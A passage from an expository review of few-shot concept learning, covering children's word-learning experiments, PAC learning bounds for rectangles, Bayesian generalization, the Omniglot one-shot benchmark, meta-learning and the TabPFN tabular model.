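Such accounts can explain why timing matters, which the Bayesian model is not designed to do. They are less able to explain why it matters who chose the examples, as Spencer and colleagues acknowledge. Memory for three similar objects should not depend much on whether a teacher or the learner picked them. The size of this effect is therefore important for both sides, and it was small in the replications.

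### What children know, and what they ask

The Bayesian model also predicts that children who know more categories should generalize more narrowly, because a child who has never distinguished Labradors from other dogs cannot conclude that "fep" means "Labrador", however many Labradors she sees. Jenkins and colleagues tested this in two experiments with children aged three to five and found the reverse. After several examples from one subordinate category, the children with more category knowledge generalized more broadly than both the less knowledgeable children and adults. The model could not reproduce this even when the researchers built its tree from children's own similarity ratings. They suggest that it might if it also included what children know about the forms of words. Until someone shows that, the result counts against the model's description of how children's knowledge enters the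 prior.

The effect also varies by category. Caplan cites work by Wang and Trueswell in which the gap between one example and three was about 50 percentage points for Dalmatians but only 10 or zero for goldfish and monarch butterflies. One goldfish may already suggest "goldfish" rather than "fish", so more examples would do little to narrow the meaning. A Bayesian model could represent this with a different prior for each category, but unless researchers measured those priors independently, the model could fit almost any result.

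In *Children explore conservatively when learning novel word extensions*, a more recent paper, Zettersten, Chen and Lew-Williams taught six invented words to 83 children aged five to eight and 60 adults. After seeing one clownfish or three, for example, a participant could pick one more picture and find out whether the word applied to it. Children and adults then extended the word to other fish more often if they had begun with one clownfish, and the effect was about the same in both groups. This support for the original finding is weakened because the experimenters gave the words in the single-example rounds broader meanings on average, so some of the difference may have come from what participants discovered when they picked a picture.

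The children chose cautiously, most often asking about the closest match to what they had already seen, such as another clownfish. The youngest did this most, while older children asked about less similar pictures more often. The answer for another clownfish would be yes whether the word meant "clownfish", "fish" or "sea creature", so it could not help the child choose between these meanings. Asking about a different fish or an octopus would have been more informative, just as near misses were more informative for Winston's program than another ordinary arch. When children or adults did ask a question that could separate the meanings, they were much more likely to extend the word to the level they had asked about after a yes than after a no.

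## Learning a rectangle: how many examples a guarantee requires

The "fep" experiments don't establish how many examples are enough. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies this question, often starts with the task of finding a rectangle. Psychologists have tested people on the same task.

Suppose a doctor wants to know which levels of cholesterol and insulin are healthy. Each has an unknown lower and upper limit. On a chart with cholesterol along the bottom and insulin up the side, the healthy patients fall inside a rectangle, and the doctor has to locate its four edges from the patients seen so far. The rectangle is axis-aligned (its sides are parallel to the axes) because the limits for one substance do not depend on the level of the other. Tenenbaum used this version in his 1998 paper. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses papayas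 instead, with color and softness as the measurements and tastiness as the concept.

### Probably approximately correct

No finite number of patients can determine the rectangle's edges exactly, and an unlucky doctor may keep seeing very similar patients. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that allows for both problems, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

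The learner receives m labeled examples drawn independently from a distribution it does not know. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of concepts if, for any concept in the class, any distribution, and any positive ε and δ, it produces a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples.

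A very simple algorithm works for rectangles: draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the healthy patients seen so far, and ignore the other patients. In the course notes *Notes 7*, Chan (2021) proves that it works, roughly as follows.

1. The smallest rectangle always lies inside the true one. Its only mistakes are healthy patients in the gap between the two, whom it calls unhealthy.
2. Along the top edge of the true rectangle, mark off a strip just deep enough to contain a share ε/4 of all patients. Do the same along the other three edges. (If the whole rectangle contains less than ε of the patients, the error cannot exceed ε anyway.)
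3. If at least one example falls in each strip, the gap lies entirely within the strips, so the error is at most 4 × ε/4 = ε.
4. All m examples miss the top strip with a probability of (1 − ε/4)^m. The probability that they miss at least one of the four strips is at most four times this.
5. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), that probability is at most 4e^(−εm/4). It is no more than δ if

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

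For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is 40 × ln 80, or 175.3, so 176 patients are enough, including both healthy and unhealthy ones. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this only to 332, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing the error to 1% at 95% confidence has a much larger effect, increasing the number to 1,753. Each further measurement adds two edges, so a doctor with ten measurements instead of two would need 1,199 patients for the original error and confidence.

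### Why a larger hypothesis space needs more data

The argument with strips works only for shapes like rectangles. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, notes from a Princeton course, give a bound for any finite hypothesis space. If the space contains |H| hypotheses and the learner picks any one that fits all its examples, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

A hypothesis with an error above ε fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, and any of them could fit by luck, so the learner needs enough examples to make it unlikely that even one does.

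Schapire demonstrated this in class. He asked his students to label the numbers from 1 to 30 with zeros and ones, then compared their answers with labels chosen by coin flips. The student who did best on the first ten numbers got 20% of them wrong, but got 40% of the next ten wrong. Because the labels were random, nobody could expect to do better than 50% on new numbers. If 1,000 students guessed at random, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them got all of the first ten right.

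A learner needs far more examples if it allows every possible concept. Suppose objects are described by twenty yes-or-no attributes, which gives 2^20 different objects, a little over a million. If a concept is a list of required attributes, there are also 2^20 hypotheses, and 169 examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. If any set of objects can be a concept, the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, which is about seven times the number of different objects and enough that the learner could memorize the labels.

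Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a learner that remembers every papaya it has tasted and calls all the others bad. It makes no mistakes on its examples, but in their illustration half of all papayas are tasty, so it is wrong about half of the new ones. Doing well on the examples and badly on everything else is called overfitting.

Counting hypotheses can also greatly overstate the number of examples needed. If a computer stores each edge of a rectangle as a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^256 rectangles, and the formula gives 1,805 examples, ten times as many as the strips did. Most of those rectangles are nearly identical to others, but the formula counts each one separately. Learning theorists therefore often use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For rectangles in the plane it is 4, however finely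 the computer stores the edges. For a given error and confidence, the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

### No learner suits every concept

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that needs few examples for every possible concept. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof of one version. Suppose a learner sees m examples and there are more than 2m possible objects. Then for any learning algorithm, there is a distribution of examples on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error above 1/8, even though some rule labels every object correctly.

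The proof uses 2m equally likely objects and considers every way of labeling them. The m examples leave at least half of the objects unseen. By Mitchell's argument about unbiased learners, any answer about an unseen object is wrong under half of the labelings, so the learner's error averaged over all labelings is at least 25%. For at least one labeling, then, its error averaged over samples of m examples is at least 25%. Since no error can exceed 100%, this average implies at least a one-in-seven chance of an error above 1/8.

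David Wolpert proved an older, starker version in 1996. In Goldblum and colleagues' summary, every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen examples right across all possible yes-or-no problems. Learning is still possible under both versions, since a labeling that defeats one algorithm may be easy for another whose assumptions happen to fit it. But an algorithm does well on some concepts only by doing badly on others, and Ben-David (2024) concluded in lecture slides that there can be no best learner. 176 patients are enough for the rectangle learner because it considers only rectangles. If healthy patients formed a ring around an unhealthy middle, its rectangle would still include the middle after a million examples.

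### Tenenbaum's Bayesian rectangles

Tenenbaum asked what a learner should conclude from only a few healthy patients and no unhealthy ones. His hypothesis space contains every axis-aligned rectangle. He assumed that the examples are a random sample from the true rectangle, so the size principle applies, with size measured by area. His simplest prior has no preferred location or scale, and gives a side of length s a weight proportional to 1/s.

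Murphy derives the result for a single measurement. Suppose n examples span a range r, and a new patient is a distance d beyond the nearest example.

1. An interval of length s that contains all the examples has a weight of 1/s from the prior and 1/s^n from the likelihood.
2. Adding up the weights of all the intervals that cover a stretch of length r gives a total proportional to 1/r^(n−1).
3. The intervals that also contain the new patient have to cover a stretch of length r + d, so their total is proportional to 1/(r + d)^(n−1).
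4. The second total divided by the first is the probability that the new patient's level is healthy:

P = 1 / (1 + d/r)^(n−1)

For a rectangle, the probabilities for the two measurements are multiplied. With a single example, the range is zero and the formula is undefined, because one patient isn't enough to estimate the scale.

Suppose the healthy insulin readings so far run from 40 to 60 in some unit, so r is 20. The table shows the probability that a reading above 60 is healthy.

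| Healthy examples | Reading of 65 | Reading of 70 | Reading of 80 | Distance at which the probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 20 |
| 5 | 41% | 20% | 6% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 13% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.6 |

The narrowing makes sense because two random points span a third of an interval on average, five span two thirds, and ten span about 82%. The spread of the examples also matters. If the five readings had run from 20 to 60, the probability for 70 would be 41% instead of 20%.

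Learning the boundary still takes more examples than learning the meaning of a word. Murphy contrasts the three examples people need to settle on "Dalmatian" with the tens needed here. Every rectangle, like every interval in the number game, has many alternatives that are only slightly larger.

### How people draw the rectangle

Tenenbaum tested the model on six people. On each trial they saw dots on a blank screen and used a mouse to draw their best guess at the rectangle. He described the dots as random examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels. The number of dots ranged from 2 to 50, and their horizontal and vertical spread ranged from a quarter of a unit to 8 units in a window 24 units wide. Each person completed all 216 combinations.

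People drew their rectangles further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and closer to the dots when there were more of them. Neither of the two older rules that Tenenbaum considered predicts this. The first, which has the PAC guarantee, draws the smallest rectangle that fits the dots, so it never extends beyond them. The second, weak Bayes, leaves out the size principle, so it extends the rectangle by the same distance whatever the number or spread of the dots.

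The Bayesian model reproduced both patterns. With only a few dots, the simplest prior predicts that the extension will keep growing in proportion to the dots' spread, but people's extensions leveled off. People could see the size of the window, so they had reason to doubt that the rectangle was huge. Tenenbaum got a close fit with a prior that favors rectangles of a typical size, which he set at 5 units. He tested only six people and chose the typical size to suit their answers, but neither of the older rules could have matched the pattern with any setting.

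The choice of prior has a large effect when there are few examples. *Continuous Concepts & Shepard's Law*, part of an online programming tutorial, uses three observed examples of a concept, at 9, 10 and 11 on a scale from 0 to 20. The probability that 13 also belongs to the concept is 34% with a flat prior over intervals and 9% with a prior that favors short intervals.

If someone records an unhealthy patient as healthy, the smallest rectangle stretches to include that patient and never shrinks back. But Murphy describes an extension of the Bayesian model that allows for such stray examples. Suppose one reading in twenty is a stray that could fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If nine readings run from 40 to 60 and a tenth is 90, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the tenth is a stray. If the only other readings are 40 and 60, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the reading of 90 is not a stray.

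### Why 176 and 5 are not rival answers

The Bayesian learner's five examples and the PAC learner's 176 are answers to different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the Bayesian learner can do the same thing with fewer examples.

The 176 examples are enough for every possible distribution of patients, but the proof does not show that so many are necessary. If all the patients were healthy and spread evenly over the true rectangle, about 75 would be enough. The Bayesian learner assumes this even spread. With the simplest prior, it also needs about 75 examples to be 95% sure that the smallest rectangle covers at least 90% of the true one. After ten examples, it expects that rectangle to cover only 67%. Its advantage is that it can give sensible graded answers long before it reaches the accuracy the guarantee requires, and from positive examples alone.

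Those answers depend on their assumptions. Suppose healthy insulin levels run from 0 to 100, but the doctor works at a clinic where all the patients fall between 25 and 75. Ten healthy patients there might have readings from 30 to 70. The formula would then give a reading of 95 only about a 1% chance of being healthy, even though 95 is a healthy level. The PAC guarantee would still hold for that clinic's future patients, but it would not cover patients elsewhere, because it applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the old ones.

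Without assumptions about the distribution, five examples guarantee very little, even for a learner that settled on one hypothesis before seeing them. A hypothesis that is wrong 45% of the time still classifies all five examples correctly about one time in twenty. Five correct classifications therefore establish, with 95% confidence, only that the hypothesis is wrong at most about 45% of the time.

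### The objection from neural networks

Large neural networks often do well with far fewer examples than these bounds suggest. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and the formula for finite spaces would require about 110 billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) points out that standard bounds for deep networks often allow error rates above 100%. Researchers call such bounds vacuous because they are true but rule out no error rate.

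In 2016 Zhang and colleagues sharpened the puzzle by showing that image networks could learn completely random labels for their training pictures, yet the same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real. They argued that deep learning required a new account of generalization. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees. He argues that the fault lies with bounds that penalize a learner for everything it could have learned, and that an older kind of bound depends on what it did learn. With n examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

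true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where P(h) is the weight that a prior, fixed before the examples, gives to the chosen hypothesis. If all the hypotheses have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln |H|, and the size of the space counts in full. If the prior favors simple hypotheses and the network finds one, the rest of the space hardly matters. The bound also remains valid if the prior is badly wrong, in which case it only becomes loose. Tenenbaum's probabilities have no such protection.

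The usual prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, so a trained network counts as simple if it compresses into a small file. Wilson cites a 2022 bound on the error of a network with millions of weights that sorts small photographs into ten categories. With 95% confidence, the network's error was at most 16.6%, whereas random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

This explanation works only if networks tend to find simple solutions. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by rearranging tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and feeding them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned compressible solutions that generalized. Language models also favored simple number sequences, even before training. Wilson reports that the preference is often stronger in larger networks, but regards the reason as an open question.

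More recent work extends these guarantees to language models with billions of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress a network by recording how to retrain it. A student network generates possible training texts, and a teacher network, which learns from real data, picks the ones the student will train on. Anyone with the untrained student and a list of the picks can rebuild the trained student, and the list takes few bits to store when the two networks nearly agree. Larger students needed fewer bits than smaller ones at the same level of performance, and the resulting bounds became tighter as the models grew. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) had reported the same trend in the bounds using cruder compression.

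The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates an ordinarily trained network. It is also available only after training, so researchers cannot use it to decide how many examples to collect. Qiu and colleagues' models had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, or 20 billion for a model with a billion weights. Their results help explain why a huge network can learn from a huge dataset without merely memorizing it, but they do not show that the network could have learned the same things from a small dataset.

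*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers smaller datasets, where only a few examples are available for choosing a language model's prompt. There are so many possible prompts that a bound with an uninformative prior can be vacuous when examples are scarce. A prior that captures some of the task's structure can make the bound tight enough to be useful.

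## Handwritten characters: Omniglot, program learning and neural networks

A handwritten letter is much more complicated than a rectangle, which four numbers can define. Yet people who see a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet once can usually recognize it in someone else's handwriting. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced a test of this ability and a Bayesian program that did as well on it as people. Neural networks have since matched that performance on part of the test, but mostly after training on thousands of other characters.

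### One new character among twenty

The test uses the Omniglot data set, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some of the alphabets are in everyday use, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, while others come from television shows and video games. Lake and colleagues paid people online to copy the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad. They collected 20 drawings of each character, each by a different person, and recorded the movements used to draw them as well as the finished images.

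In the one-shot test, the learner sees one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings by another person, each showing a different character from the same alphabet. Random guessing gives an error rate of 95%. Before the test, a program may train on 964 characters from 30 "background" alphabets, none of which appear in the test.

### A character as a drawing program

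Lake and colleagues called their method Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). Each concept is a small program that draws a character, with some randomness so that no two drawings are identical. The *Supplementary Material* to the same paper describes how BPL generates a new character.

1. It chooses the number of strokes. A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts.
2. It divides each stroke into sub-strokes, which are simple movements separated by brief pauses.
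3. It picks each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 basic movements. The choice depends on the previous movement, so common sequences such as right angles come up often.
4. It decides where each stroke begins. In the background alphabets, about 50% of strokes start somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one and 5% at the beginning of one. The other 34% start independently.

Running the finished program produces a drawing. Each run adds motor noise, meaning small random changes to the shape and size of the sub-strokes and to the points where strokes join. BPL then shifts and rescales the whole drawing, lays ink along the pen's path, and adds blur and stray pixels.

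Lake and colleagues chose this structure, but BPL learned most of its parameters from the background alphabets. It built the library by grouping about 55,000 recorded sub-strokes. To estimate the motor noise, the researchers fitted programs to drawings of background characters and measured how much each program had to change to fit another drawing of the same character.

BPL needs its estimate of motor noise to learn from one example. Tenenbaum's formula for healthy insulin levels was undefined after a single patient, because one point doesn't indicate the scale. BPL also starts from a single example, but it has already learned how much two drawings of the same character usually differ.

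As in the number game, BPL multiplies the likelihoods of the drawings, so several drawings that agree can raise the probability of a program that fits them. An odd drawing lowers a program's probability but rarely rules it out, because the noise in the model makes almost any image possible.

### Recovering the strokes from one image

For a new character, BPL gets only the image, not the pen movements. There are far too many possible programs to check each one, so it searches for a few good ones.

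1. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel, which leaves a skeleton with a node at each line end and fork.
2. An imaginary pen takes a random walk over the skeleton until it has covered every line. At a fork, it prefers the path that bends least. BPL repeats this to get up to 150 candidate drawings.
3. It splits the strokes into sub-strokes, scores the candidates, and adjusts the best ones to fit the image more closely.
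4. It keeps the five most probable programs and weights them by their scores.

To judge whether a second drawing shows the same character, BPL adjusts the noise in each of the five programs to fit that drawing. The second drawing gets a high score if at least one program can produce it with an ordinary amount of noise. BPL also fits programs for the second drawing to the first. It then chooses the candidate character with the best combined score. Adding up the scores from the five programs is a rough form of the hypothesis averaging in the number game.

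### Results in 2015

In the one-shot test, 40 people made errors 4.5% of the time and BPL 3.3%. The human figure may be too high, because people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, had an error rate of 13.5%. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two drawings show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%. Comparing drawings only by the distance between their inked points gave an error rate of 38.8%.

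Lake and colleagues also disabled parts of BPL. The error rate rose to 14.0% when BPL had to draw every character as one continuous curve instead of building it from strokes, and to 11.0% when they tripled the motor noise. BPL therefore needed both its built-in structure and what it had learned from other alphabets.

Recognition was one of five tasks. In another, people and BPL each saw a new character once and drew new versions of it. Judges then tried to tell nine drawings by BPL from nine by people. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. With the motor noise tripled, judges identified the machine 80% of the time.

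BPL did slightly worse when judges watched videos of the drawing process, and they identified its videos 59% of the time. In the last two tasks, people and BPL invented characters, either in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet or with no restriction. Judges identified BPL's inventions 49% and 51% of the time, respectively. However, BPL does not explicitly represent some features that people notice in characters, such as symmetry, parallel lines and optional parts like the crossbar on a 7.

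### Classifying with prototypes

Within two years, meta-learning had greatly improved the networks' results. Researchers had trained earlier networks to recognize the background characters and then reused the learned features. Meta-learning instead trains the network on the one-shot test itself, with new characters each time.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) describe a simple version in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Their network converts each drawing into 64 numbers, which act as coordinates in a 64-dimensional space. It then classifies a test drawing as follows.

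1. It finds the coordinates of the known drawings of each character and averages them. The average is the character's prototype. If there is only one drawing, that drawing is the prototype.
2. It measures the squared distance d from the test drawing to each prototype.
3. It gives each character a weight of e^(−d) and divides by the total, so that the weights become probabilities.

If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 4 and 6, for example, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and less than 1%.

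Each training episode resembles the test. The training procedure picks 60 characters at random, uses one drawing of each as the prototype, and gives the network five more drawings of each to classify. It then adjusts the weights to bring these additional drawings closer to the right prototypes. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network can classify drawings of a new character once it has computed a prototype for it.

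A prototypical network responds to further examples differently from a Bayesian learner. It represents each character by a prototype, the average of its drawings' coordinates, so a second drawing with exactly the same coordinates as the first changes none of the probabilities. Additional drawings help only by making the average more representative. In Snell and colleagues' test, the error rate fell from 4.0% with one drawing per character to 1.1% with five. A conflicting example shifts the prototype toward itself, so one mislabeled drawing in five moves it a fifth of the way from the average of the other four to the mislabeled one.

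### How much training came before the one example

Snell and colleagues' 4.0% error rate comes from an easier test than the one on which people had a 4.5% error rate. They used a test that other researchers had introduced in 2016, in which the 20 candidates came from different alphabets and were therefore easier to tell apart. They also used more background characters, training on 1,200 characters and counting each one's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as additional characters, for a total of 4,800.

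In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retrained a prototype network for the original test. The table compares its error rates with those of other methods.

| Method | Background characters | 20 candidates from | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 964 | One alphabet | 3.3% |
| BPL | 146 | One alphabet | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 964 | One alphabet | 13.5% |
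| Convolutional network | 146 | One alphabet | 23.2% |
| Prototype network | 964 | One alphabet | 13.7% |
| Prototype network | 146 | One alphabet | 30.1% |
| Prototype network | 3,856, with rotations | One alphabet | 6.0% |
| Prototype network | 4,800, with rotations | Different alphabets | 4.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | 3,856, with rotations and distortions | One alphabet | 1.5% |

The rows with 146 characters are averages over two sets of five background alphabets. With so few background characters, BPL's error rate rose only slightly, while the prototype network's more than doubled. The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that looks back and forth between two images, had the lowest error rate. But it needed four times as many background characters as BPL, as well as randomly stretched and shifted copies of the drawings.

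"One-shot" therefore describes only how many examples of the new character the learner gets. BPL had about 19,000 background drawings (20 per character), or about 2,900 with five alphabets. Snell and colleagues' network had 96,000, counting rotations. Each of its training episodes used 360 drawings, and Lake and colleagues put the number of episodes for such networks in the tens of thousands. The network therefore processed millions of images, many of them repeats, before its first test on a new character. Language models are a more extreme case because they train on vast amounts of text before they receive the examples in a prompt.

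People have background experience too. Most adults know only one or a few alphabets, so Lake and colleagues consider the five-alphabet version a fairer comparison. But adults have also spent years looking at objects and drawing, and nobody has a good way to convert that experience into an equivalent number of characters.

Researchers continued to use the easier versions. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work on Omniglot used candidates from different alphabets, and that networks had reached human level on the original test only by relying heavily on altered copies. By 2022, Sun, Tu and Guyon had proposed a harder replacement, *OmniPrint*, because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot classification. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all the alphabets and trains on 1,298 characters, so its test characters can come from alphabets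 that the network has already seen.

### The dispute over built-in structure

BPL needs less background training because its designers gave it strokes, sub-strokes and relations, and because it learned from recordings of pen movements. Lake and colleagues conceded that such assumptions are controversial but considered them "so far necessary for training from limited background experience". Critics, such as Hansen and colleagues in their 2017 commentary *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, wanted learners to acquire this structure themselves.

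Critics can argue that BPL's knowledge of pens is of no use outside drawing. Lake and colleagues suggest that a similar program could learn spoken words by assembling them from speech sounds, but someone would have to design it. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, applied nearly the same network to photographs of objects, although it did far worse than on characters. Given one example of each of five candidates, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

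Later experiments gave some support to building structure into the model. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compared three networks that generate characters and found that the one with the strongest built-in division into parts generalized best. This hybrid used a neural network to model the complicated correlations between parts, so its designers had to specify less than BPL's did.

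*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a model that, unlike BPL, has no background training on other alphabets. It did about as well as BPL at producing new drawings of a character, and its classification was good but not excellent. This suggests that learning from other alphabets is less necessary than Lake and colleagues thought, at least for drawing. The model still has an inductive bias, which comes entirely from its design.

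Networks had made much less progress on the other Omniglot tasks when Lake and colleagues reviewed progress in 2019. Some networks drew new examples that varied too much to be the same character, and others barely changed the original. Many ran separate strokes together. Networks that tried to invent characters in the style of an alphabet often produced blurry shapes. Networks seemed close to inventing characters freely, but researchers had not checked whether they were copying their training data. No new system had attempted all five tasks.

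Later hybrid models covered more of the tasks. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) describes a single model built to do several of them. In *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022) presented a model that learned to draw with strokes from images alone, without pen recordings. It matched the best existing systems on the subset of tasks they tried. The 2019 assessment of purely neural systems predates today's large image generators and may no longer hold.

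### Starting weights as a prior

A network can also acquire a useful bias through its starting weights, as in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017.

1. Copy the network and train the copy for a few steps on a few examples of one task.
2. Test the copy on other examples of the same task.
3. Adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would do better after the same brief training.
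4. Repeat with many other tasks.

On the easier Omniglot test, MAML's error rate was 4.2%, close to that of the prototype network.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, argue that this procedure amounts to learning a prior. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 2, and a weight of 10 would best fit the examples of a new task. If each training step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, three steps bring the weight to about 5.9, roughly halfway. A Bayesian learner would reach the same estimate with a bell-shaped prior that was centered on 2 and had about as much influence as the examples. The starting weight acts as the center of the prior, and stopping early keeps the learner near it. After twenty steps the weight would be about 9.9, and the prior would hardly matter.

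Grant and colleagues prove that the match is exact for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The match is only approximate for neural networks. Even for linear regression, the prior depends on the training procedure. MAML averages the error over the examples, so three steps would take the weight to 5.9 whether there were five examples or five hundred like them. A Bayesian learner with a fixed prior would move closer to 10 with five hundred examples than with five.

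A network with a memory can learn a new task without changing its weights. According to *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), such a network can learn to store a running summary of the examples in its internal activity, and with enough training it updates this summary almost as an ideal Bayesian learner would. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learned networks can therefore stand in for Bayesian models of human behavior, even where the exact Bayesian calculation is impractical.

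### Distilling a prior into a network

If the tasks used in meta-learning determine the network's bias, researchers can choose the bias by choosing the tasks. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, drew 10,000 concepts from a Bayesian prior that favors short logical rules. They used MAML to train a network on these concepts and compared it with people in earlier experiments.

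In one of these experiments, people saw nine objects with four yes-or-no features each, all labeled A or B. They then classified all 16 possible objects. People put one of the objects they had not seen in category A 82% of the time. The network gave that object an 84% probability of being in A, and the original Bayesian model gave it 95%. Over all 16 objects, the network's R² with people's answers was 0.95. An identical network with random starting weights had an R² of 0, because after the same brief training it gave every object a 52% probability. This shows how much the starting weights help when training is brief, but not how well an ordinary network would do with longer training.

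McCoy and Griffiths had used the same method for artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. On 56 new languages, their network needed about as many examples as a Bayesian learner by Yang and Piantadosi, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. Their network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days. This speed let McCoy and Griffiths train the network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which was too much for the Bayesian learner.

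Whether the network had acquired a Bayesian prior is in dispute. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that 25,000 training episodes had only given the network a good starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues let training continue for about 50 passes, the network got worse at predicting new strings. The prior also faded with further training in the example with one weight. Further computation on the same data cannot outweigh a true Bayesian learner's prior, though more data can.

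Well and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping might work as a prior, as Grant and colleagues proposed. But they object that the proof covers only linear regression, and that nothing ensures that a fixed number of passes reproduces the prior McCoy and Griffiths started with.

They also tested the network on longer strings. In one language, every string consists of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 a's, the network correctly identified where a string should end only up to 38 a's. With 100,000 examples, the limit was 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the rule itself, which works at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this difference because they scored both learners on only the 25 most common strings, which are short. Still, 38 a's is more than twice the number in the longest training example, so the network had done more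 than memorize.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) proposes instead that meta-learning gives the network useful circuits, such as a rough counter, and not a preference for simple rules. If so, the best training tasks would be those that require such circuits, even if the tasks are less simple. A partly working counter would also be consistent with the network's failure on long strings.

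### TabPFN: learning to predict from synthetic data

Prior-data fitted networks avoid the question of when to stop, because their weights do not change on a new task. They learn from artificial data sets in which some of the answers are hidden. For instance, a computer could generate millions of "fep" games in the world of nine animals. In each game it would pick a meaning according to the prior and draw one example at random, and the task would be to predict whether a poodle is a fep. Among the games that show a Dalmatian, the answer would be yes 65% of the time, which matches the result from Bayes' rule. A network that learned to predict the answers well would therefore also give a probability of 65%, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it.

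TabPFN applies this idea to tables, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). To make each table, a program generates a random diagram of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and uses some of the resulting quantities as columns. The program also adds complications such as missing values. The network learns to fill in hidden entries in one column, using the other columns and the rows where that entry is known.

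Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards, but it only has to happen once. A user then gives TabPFN a table that includes the rows with unknown answers, and it predicts those answers in a single pass. Its predictions approximate those of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the program that generated the synthetic tables. That prior is very broad, and nobody has to write it as a formula.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on real data sets with up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, TabPFN did better on average in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods after four hours of tuning. But "small data" here usually means hundreds or thousands of rows, many more than the one to five examples used in few-shot learning.

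In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* presented a version that accepts up to a million rows. This version ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables. On a harder benchmark, carefully tuned conventional networks still did better on the largest tables. They also did better when the test rows came from a later period or a new group, such as an unfamiliar hospital, although this lead was much smaller on tables with at most 100,000 rows.

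Results on medical data are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on data about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), heart disease and breast cancer, but the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. XGBoost scored clearly higher on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found what its title states. One possible reason is that hospital databases contain enough patients for an ordinary method to learn the patterns directly, so a prior adds less.

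## Rules with probabilities: from logical grammars to language-model proposals

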